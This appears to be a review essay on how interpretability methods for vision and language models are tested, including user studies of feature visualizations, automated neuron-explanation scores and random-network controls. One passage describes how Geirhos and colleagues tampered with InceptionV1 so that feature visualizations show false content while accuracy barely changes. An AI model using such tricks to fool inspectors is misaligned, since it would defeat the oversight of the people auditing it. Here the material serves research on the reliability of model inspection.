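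Controls can mislead as well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the result, because a map has little else to highlight when an image contains only one object. The paper therefore used images with more than one object, and trained one network to identify a digit and another to identify a shape. On tasks like these, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the checks. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. The paper still accepts that a saliency map should depend on the model, but finds no reason in these checks to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

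Leavitt and Morcos also want experiments with users, because a saliency map can pass such a check without being useful to people. They cite a 2017 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that the maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output on new images.

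### The Donkey Kong transistor

A method is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard methods from neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and treated starting up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours".

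Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. A transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong does something simple, such as helping to add binary digits, and would probably matter for other games that nobody had tested, so calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would be misleading. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, but they knew from the chip's design that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness.

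Aggregate measures did not do much better in Jonas and Kording's study. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for finding which regions influence each other got some connections right and others wrong. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, they could recognise the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but they could not tell how the chip carried out an instruction.

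A falsifiable causal prediction can be confirmed and still mislead, as the Donkey Kong transistor shows. The experiment confirms the specific prediction that disabling this transistor will stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games, yet it would be wrong to conclude that the transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Someone who ablates a neuron and tests only a few classes could make the same mistake.

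Close study did not clearly succeed on the chip either. Jonas and Kording had its complete wiring diagram, but an algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found real patterns without explaining what the chip does. Engineers do understand the chip as a hierarchy of circuits, with transistors forming logic gates and gates forming adders. *Zoom In* argues for seeking this kind of explanation in neural networks, but people designed the chip's circuits to work that way, unlike the circuits in InceptionV1, which nobody designed.

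### Explaining very large models

The chip has 3,510 transistors, while the largest AI models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should not expect to understand such models from the bottom up. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If a model could be explained that briefly, they argue, the model itself might be made far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which often carry the risks.

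Critics of inspecting features one by one point to the field's record. A months-long study of a 70-billion-parameter model only partly explained a single task, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. These critics prefer *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest.

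*Zoom In* had already offered one answer to the problem of size: circuits repeat. The ten curve detectors use much the same weights at different angles, so one explanation covers them all, along with any similar circuits that form in other models. Olah and colleagues thought such recurring patterns might eventually matter more than individual circuits. *Curve Detectors* also reported that the basics of a neuron family were easy to understand, and AI agents can now do some of the remaining work. In defense of interpretability's record, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had cited recent papers in which it helped explain patterns in DNA and protein data. He did so in the essay that Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding to.

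The argument about compression is weaker than it looks, because nobody has to keep the whole explanation in mind at once. An engineer can understand an adder without thinking about the rest of the chip. But errors accumulate in an explanation with many parts. If a behaviour depends on 100 circuits, and each description is right 99% of the time with independent errors, all 100 will be right together only 37% of the time. The worry about rare cases is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to aggregate measures, since averages hide rare cases too. Representation engineering is also closer to the work on circuits than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, because *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction that can involve many neurons.

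### Agreement and disagreement

Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and Olah and Jermyn want numbers where appropriate. Both pairs warn that researchers can easily fool themselves by looking at examples, and accept that a convincing saliency map proves little without further argument or experiment. *Zoom In* calls for falsifiable claims as much as Leavitt and Morcos do.

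Leavitt and Morcos disagree most clearly with Olah and Jermyn about how to treat a striking pattern before anyone has tested it. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. Olah and Jermyn consider a sufficiently striking and complex pattern to be strong evidence that something real is there. Both can be right if the patterns are striking for different reasons. Guided backpropagation's maps looked right because they matched what people expected to see, whereas the curve weights are hard to explain by chance even if you have no expectations about what they do.

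They also disagree about what to do when there is no trusted measure. Leavitt and Morcos would still try to find one, because they think a claim that can't be quantified may be impossible to refute. Olah and Jermyn would be suspicious of early measures and keep going back to the examples.

The remaining dispute is about what to study. Leavitt and Morcos concluded from the experiments on class selectivity that researchers should focus on properties spread across many neurons. The Clarity team mostly began with single neurons but allowed that other directions might sometimes be more useful. Gorton's curve features give Leavitt and Morcos some support because the neuron-by-neuron study had missed them, but the tests that identified these features came from that study.

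## Testing whether people can predict what a neuron responds to

Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to test their explanations on people. One way is to show someone images that explain a neuron and then ask how the neuron will respond to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues did this for InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used the kind of feature visualization that the Clarity team had used on its curve detectors.

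### Choosing between two photographs

Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron on one side of the screen and nine that activate it most weakly on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the neuron's activation range. Participants had to pick the one that activated the neuron more strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some trials used photographs as the reference images, some used feature visualizations, and some had no reference images.

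Ten people familiar with such networks answered questions about 45 neurons. They were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with feature visualizations and close to 50% with no reference images. With photographs they were also almost four seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more than the visualizations.

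The two test images were photographs. This seems reasonable, even if it may give photographs an unfair advantage, because people who inspect a neuron usually want to know how it responds to real images.

In a second experiment, 13 laypeople did about as well as 10 experts. When participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 64% with a feature visualization.

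Nine of the 45 neurons in the first experiment were hand-picked for clarity, and people did only slightly better on them than on the random ones. This comparison tests critics' suspicion that published feature visualizations look clear because researchers pick the clearest neurons. Nine neurons are too few to measure a small difference precisely, but a large one would probably have shown up.

The task was designed to be easy. The strongly activating test photograph was always among the top 110 out of 50,000, so the 92% is close to the best people can do. It is weak evidence about how well they understand a neuron's response to more ordinary photographs.

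### Predicting the effect of a change

Feature visualization is supposed to show what causes a neuron to activate, which can be hard to tell from photographs. Most photographs of a dog's eyes also show the rest of its face, so a neuron that activates on them might be responding to either. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the activation changes when part of the photograph is hidden.

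Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can predict a neuron's response by showing crowd workers two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering about a sixth of it. In one copy, the square was placed to minimize the neuron's activation, and in the other, to maximize it. The workers had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more.

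| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs (plain, partly blurred or mixed with feature visualizations) | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People can get 60% without any help because some guesses are better than others. For example, always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would have scored 63%. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Feature visualizations had a utility of 7 percentage points here, compared with roughly 32 in the earlier task.

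Carelessness probably doesn't explain the crowd workers' low scores, since the study's two first authors took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. A fixed-size square may have been too crude to cover exactly what activates a neuron, and more precise edits to the photographs might have favoured feature visualizations. So far, there is no good evidence that feature visualizations reveal the causes of a neuron's response better than photographs do.

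### Feature visualizations that mislead

The participants might have misunderstood accurate images, but the images themselves can also be wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. The circuit contains a neuron, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but has a feature visualization of a doughnut.

The circuit includes a classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is an easy distinction, because the synthetic images look nothing like photographs at any stage of the optimisation. Two other neurons copy the network's existing doughnut and feather neurons, but the classifier silences one copy or the other by subtracting a large number, such as 100, before the ReLU:

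- doughnut copy = ReLU(doughnut − 100 × classifier)
- feather copy = ReLU(feather − 100 × (1 − classifier))

Neuron A adds the two copies. Here is how it behaves with some made-up activations.

| Input | Doughnut neuron | Feather neuron | Classifier | Doughnut copy | Feather copy | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
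| Synthetic feathers | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic doughnut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Feature visualization uses only synthetic images, so it produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit across the last layer, which gave every neuron the feature visualization of a different neuron. They could also make a neuron's feature visualization show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

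A second method needed no classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate neurons far more strongly than photographs do, so the group added components that stay inactive until activation exceeds the level any photograph produces. All 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical feature visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require tampering with the model, which is more of a concern for an outside auditor than for a researcher studying an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They used neurons in the last layer, where each neuron's class is known, and compared how photographs and feature visualizations of a class activate the earlier layers. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of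 the network, a class's feature visualization scored close to 0 against photographs of the same class. The feature visualization for "cat" therefore activates the cat neuron largely through different activations in the earlier layers than photographs of cats produce.

Even with better optimisation, the extremes of a function would reveal little about the rest of it. Suppose two neurons respond only to brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first neuron's activation equals the brightness. The second's stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.99, then rises to 1. Both activations are lowest for a black image and highest for a white one, so the neurons have the same feature visualizations, but at a brightness of 0.8 the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 0. Someone who already knew that the graph was a straight line could work out the rest from its two ends. Geirhos and colleagues proved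 that without such strong prior knowledge, feature visualization can't guarantee a correct prediction even of whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the neuron's range.

This result is about guarantees, and the 82% accuracy in the first experiment suggests that feature visualizations of real neurons are usually informative. In manual inspection, one striking image is not enough to justify confidence about what a neuron responds to. Geirhos and colleagues recommend exploring with feature visualization and confirming with other methods, including dataset examples. *Curve Detectors* mostly did this, except when it used feature visualization to look for curves that Cammarata had missed.

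### Nine models and 767 neurons

Larger models might have clearer neurons, because a model with more neurons could store fewer features in each. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave people the two-photograph task for neurons from nine models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, which has about 13 times as many weights. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

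With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Photographs helped more than feature visualizations wherever the study compared them. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs were slightly harder. The study tested at least 84 randomly chosen neurons per model, a sample size meant to detect differences of about 10 percentage points. Model size could still have a smaller effect, but clearly not one comparable to the rise in classification accuracy across the same models, from about 60% to 85%.

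The 80% accuracy also depends on testing people with extreme photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were feature visualizations. The neurons that were easiest in the original task did not reliably stay easy. Someone who labels a neuron from the images that activate it most may therefore have little idea how it responds to other images.

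### Replacing people with image similarity

Testing every neuron in GoogLeNet like this would have cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program, an idea that *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had also explored. The program works as follows:

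1. It measures how similar each test photograph is to every reference image, using DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of similarity.
2. For each test photograph, it subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating images from the average similarity to the strongly activating ones.
3. It subtracts the weak photograph's result from the strong photograph's. A positive difference means that the program would choose correctly.
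4. It converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, and averages this over 20 pairs of test photographs.

The average is the *machine interpretability score*. It correlated with people's accuracy at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual neurons. Because the human data were noisy, even a perfect measure would have reached a correlation of only about 0.82 across individual neurons.

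Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict which neurons people would find easy or hard. In both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring neurons that nobody had tested, then showed them to 236 people. As predicted, people found the high-scoring neurons easier than random ones and the low-scoring neurons harder. This is better evidence than the correlations because the predictions were made before the neurons were tested.

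The program then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. In a ResNet-50 that the group trained themselves, the score rose sharply during the first epoch and then declined, much like class selectivity in most of the network that Ranadive and colleagues studied. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

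A high score does not show that a neuron does anything useful. The ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, when its weights were random, apparently because many of its neurons responded to colour.

### Solving the task by elimination

In the two-photograph task, people can choose correctly without understanding what activates the neuron. If the weakly activating images all show corn and so does one of the test photographs, the other photograph must be the answer. Some of Borowski's participants described this strategy in interviews after the experiment. The trials without reference images could not measure how much it helped, because they left out the weakly activating images along with the strongly activating ones.

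Colin and colleagues measured the effect in 2026 by keeping the weakly activating images and replacing only the strong ones. The replacements came from the middle of the neuron's ranking, at number 25,000 out of 50,000, so they carried little or no information about what activates it. People would have scored 50% if they could succeed only by understanding the neuron.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
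| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Improvement over this baseline | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Improvement as a share of the maximum possible | 57.5% | 56.9% |

When each model is compared with its own baseline, ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, looks more interpretable than ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had looked more interpretable before this comparison because elimination had helped people more with it.

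We can be more confident that the old order is flawed than that the new one is right. The last row of the table uses another common correction for guessing, which divides each model's improvement by the largest improvement possible. This gives 23 out of 40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4 out of 46.4 for ViT-B/32, so the models are practically tied. Neither correction supports the published order, which rested on a gap of three points while the baselines differ by more than six.

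Photographs still seem more helpful than feature visualizations, because participants also did better with them when they saw a single strongly activating image and had no weak ones to use for elimination. Rankings of models are more doubtful, including those based on the machine interpretability score. Suppose the strong test photograph has a similarity of 0.4 to both sets of reference images, while the weak one has 0.3 to the strong set and 0.7 to the weak set. The strong photograph scores 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and the weak one scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The difference is 0.4, so the program chooses correctly, even though the strong photograph is no more similar to the strong set than to the weak set.

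### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others in which participants have no wrong photograph to rule out. They tested SAE features, not neurons, from six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were *foundation models*, which are trained on large image collections and can then be used for many purposes. For each feature, participants saw a feature visualization, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where in those photographs the feature was active.

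In the test of *localizability*, people clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. A click scores 0 at the lowest point of that photograph's heatmap, 0.5 at its average value, and 1 at its highest point. Suppose 70% of the heatmap is below average and someone clicks on a point higher than 91% of it. That click is 21 of the 30 percentage points from the average to the top, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 21/30 = 0.85.

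For the *semanticity* measure, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. *Plausibility* is how well CLIP matches the description to the parts of the nine photographs where the feature fires most strongly, with chance at about 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The results come from about 13,400 responses by 377 people. Localizability scores are multiplied by 100.

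| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the foundation models, beat all four of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The comparison is fair, but it relies on only one label-trained model of that size. Colin and colleagues also concluded that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to establish this. Their correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, close to the −0.54 found across 835 models using the machine interpretability score.

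The best predictor of localizability was how concentrated a feature's activation is within the image, with a correlation of 0.91. This makes sense because a feature that fires on one small part of the image gives people something definite to point at.

Localizability also has a baseline problem. Random clicks average 0.5 only if half of the heatmap is below its mean. In the example above, where 70% is below the mean, they would average 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40. A baseline of 0.5 therefore understates how well people did on concentrated features, where a few very high values raise the mean above most of the heatmap, so this error can't explain why those features did best. People might also do well by always clicking on the main object, much as they could in the occlusion task. A control group that clicked without seeing any explanation would show how much this matters.

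Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last for localizability and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Average confidence varied little between models, so DINOv2's lead may not mean much, but people were evidently no less confident about the features they understood worst. Confidence was more informative in the 2023 study of nine models. When the references were photographs, confident answers were more often right for almost every model, but with feature visualizations this was true of two models at most. An inspector's sense of having understood a neuron is probably more reliable when it comes from photographs.

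### From an average to a single neuron

These averages can help an inspector decide where to start and estimate how common confusing neurons are. They support looking at photographs before feature visualizations, and including photographs with moderate activations. As measured by the machine interpretability score, the clearest neurons are about equally clear in all models, and most of the difference between models comes from their least interpretable neurons. An inspector who studies only clear neurons could therefore miss most of what makes one model harder to understand than another.

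The averages are much less useful for judging a particular neuron. The 2023 study collected about 30 responses for each one. If people would be right 80% of the time in the long run, 30 responses could easily give anything from 67% to 93%. Colin and colleagues collected only about one to three clicks per feature in their main experiment, because a pilot had shown that testing more features improves the estimate of a model's average more than testing each feature repeatedly. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it gives far too little data to assess one feature.

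How well people predict a neuron's response also depends on the kind of images they see. For one neuron in Borowski's first experiment, only four of ten participants chose correctly with feature visualizations, but nine did with photographs. For another neuron, it was the other way round.

People could predict a neuron's responses perfectly and still be unable to describe it correctly. The strongest images for neuron 4e:55 include both cats and cars, so a participant could match a new cat to the cats, or a new car to the cars, without considering what cats and cars have in common. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore measures polysemanticity separately from clarity and compares both measures with people's judgements.

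The two-photograph task would probably be easy with curve detector 3b:379, since curves appear so consistently in the images that activate it most. But the task would leave out weak activations, which Cammarata could study only by sorting images from every level of activation.

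## Scoring written explanations of neurons and features

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a clear but wrong description. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe a case from BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron and read the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

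In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have found a simple explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

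### Why the top sentences agree with each other

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection of text each set came from, but not whether its sentences were the most activating ones or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the sets chosen at random. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

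Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. The arrangement is like a map on which similar sentences lie close together, and a neuron's activation is like how far east a sentence lies. The ten easternmost sentences in a collection are often neighbours, so they share a topic. Another collection covers a different part of the map, so its easternmost sentences share a different topic. A reader finds a theme in both collections, although the neuron responds to neither theme. Differences between annotators also contributed, since one reported about three times as many patterns per direction as another.

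The apparent head detector among Network Dissection's rotated directions was a similar illusion. Looking beyond the top examples helped in BERT too. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily rarer, across five bands of activation in all four collections. Chance would produce such a trend in one collection for 1.7% of pairs, and in four independent collections for about one pair in 13 million. So some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning, but reading ten sentences from one source is a poor way to find it.

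### Having one model check another's explanation

Nick Cammarata, who had sorted hundreds of images by hand for the curve-detector study, later suggested having GPT-4 explain neurons instead. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned the idea into a method for both writing explanations and scoring them. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

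1. A program runs 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and records the neuron's activation on every *token*, which is a word or piece of a word.
2. GPT-4 reads the 20 pieces with the strongest activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. The program calculates the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the *explanation score*. It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones.

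Most neurons rarely fire, so a random sample of text might contain no activations. The usual scoring set therefore combined five texts that strongly activate the neuron with five random ones.

This choice makes it hard to tell a precise explanation from a vague one. For example, a neuron might output 10 for the token "2000" and 0 for every other token. Each of the ten scoring texts has ten tokens, and the five strongly activating texts each contain "2000" once. The precise explanation is "the year 2000" and the vague one is "years".

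| Explanation | Score if the texts contain no other year | Score if one random text contains "1987" | Correct predictions for 20 different years, including 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the year 2000" | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| "years" | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |

If 1% of random texts contain some other year, a sample of five will include at least one such text only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, the two explanations get exactly the same score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show that an explanation can be wrong about half of the cases it covers and still get a perfect score.

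### What happened to the best explanations

Most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores fell in later layers and in larger models. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that more than 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than people's.

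Some of the low scores probably come from the choice to explain single neurons, because no short explanation fits a neuron with several unrelated meanings. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easy to explain, alternating between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it better. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, which is a large improvement, though the search was designed to raise this score.

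Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that, by their count, scored at least 0.8. For each, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covered and put them in sentences. The group also searched a large body of text for other tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

On average, the neurons fired for 64% of the words that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the words for which the neurons fired. According to its explanation, one neuron responded to four-digit years, but it fired for 1959 and not for 2003. These 300 explanations all had scores between 0.8 and 1, and within that range, higher scores did not go with better results on the new test. The score therefore could not identify the most reliable of these high-scoring explanations, though this is little evidence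 about whether an explanation that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2.

A second test asked whether the model uses these neurons in the way the explanations suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect than random ones, while neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. A single neuron might fail to change the answer because others carry the same information, but this comparison shows that choosing neurons by their explanations also missed more effective ones.

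Some explanations are also too vague to test. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire for a question mark. Asking GPT-4 to clarify its explanations isn't reliable, so Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for them.

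### Cheaper scores

Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, and SAE dictionaries can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaces this task with simpler ones. Writing explanations for a million features with the paper's method costs about $200.

In *detection*, a language model reads an explanation and decides which of several texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Researchers often report the result as the chance that the model ranks a correct case above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

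An explanation can score well on detection by getting the general context right, even if it names the wrong token, and on fuzzing by naming the right token, even if it ignores the context. One that scores well on fuzzing and badly on detection has probably missed the context, so the two scores are more useful together. Neither score solves the problem with the feature for the year 2000 if the texts that don't activate it are chosen at random. Few of those texts contain any year, so the explanation "years" would again score about as well as "the year 2000". Texts full of other years would be a much better test.

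The choice of examples also affects the explanation itself. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on the strongest activations were often too narrow to cover weaker ones, while explanations based on every level of activation could become too broad to mean much. Cammarata also sampled every level, but he could sort the images into groups instead of covering them all with one phrase.

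Some features have no simple description in terms of the input. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but its explanation scored only 0.6 on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a score for how well an explanation fits the text a model writes when researchers change the feature's activation.

A feature's score also depends heavily on which text is sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same features on different random samples of text. The average over all features was fairly stable, but the ranking was not. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance, whether they were scored by simulation (OpenAI's original method) or detection. Detection was still the most stable score overall, while rewording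 an explanation was enough to change its fuzzing score. Researchers who select the best-explained features for closer study may therefore be selecting features that scored high only because of the sample.

### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues had shown that some saliency maps look convincing even when a network's weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of control to explanation scores. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and made several versions of each:

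- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model in which every weight was random, but with the same average and spread as the trained weights;
- the same, except that it kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start;
- a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

They trained SAEs on every version, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had a Llama model explain the features and score the explanations. Features from the random models often had fuzzing scores close to those from the trained model, especially in the larger models. Scores for the noise version were near chance, so the scoring method could at least distinguish features with no pattern.

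The scores for the random models could be accurate. Even a random network maps "Tuesday" to the same embedding every time, so its activations carry information about that token. An SAE can learn a feature for it, and "the word Tuesday" would be a correct explanation of that feature, though it would reveal nothing the network had learned.

Heap and colleagues looked for this difference by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Their measure, *entropy*, is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it falls equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Entropy therefore showed a difference that the first measure had not, but only after someone had suspected that many features were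 responding to single tokens.

Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing transformers, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones, and they do not claim that training makes no difference to what SAEs find. High scores for simple features are easier to get from text than from chess, because words carry meaning before a network processes them, while what makes a chess position important may depend on the relations among many pieces.

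In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. SAEs with parts fixed at or near random values had an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This small gap is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because one version let each feature's direction move up to 37 degrees from its random start. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular.

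### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the photographs, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 places at the usual 5% threshold produces about 50 positive results even if none of them responds to the photographs.

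*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some patterns of activation correlate with whether a review is positive, and correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the activations also predicts sentiment better than chance, and the correction would not remove that result. The activations do contain information about sentiment, because even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network has learned to recognise sentiment.

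The paper therefore proposes testing each finding against an explicit alternative, such as a fully random network, a network with a single block of layers randomised, a trained network with its activations randomly rotated, or a copy saved partway through training. These alternatives rule out different explanations. For instance, if a finding still appears when only the embeddings are trained, the later layers did not have to learn anything to produce it.

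Beating a random network is, in the paper's words, "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence, and all of them may fit a trained network better than a random one. For the made-up neuron above, "years" and "the year 2000" would both pass. To tell them apart, somebody has to think of testing a text that contains "1987".

### Programs that run their own experiments

The OpenAI method gives its explainer a fixed set of examples, so the explainer cannot test a new input such as "1987". MAIA, a 2024 system led by researchers at MIT, removed this restriction for vision models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, MAIA gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, a set of tools and a question about a neuron. GPT-4V can look up the images that most activate the neuron, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activation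 each time. It uses the results to plan the next experiment.

The MAIA team gave people the same tools as MAIA and asked them to do the same job. On artificial neurons, whose correct descriptions were known in advance, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of MILAN, an older system that describes a neuron's top images in one step. The judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to the ones people wrote.

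Later agents apply this approach to language models. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes pairs of closely matched prompts, checks where its explanation fails and revises it. It can keep several explanations for a polysemantic feature. When applied directly to neurons in a small transformer, it found some that researchers had already identified by hand.

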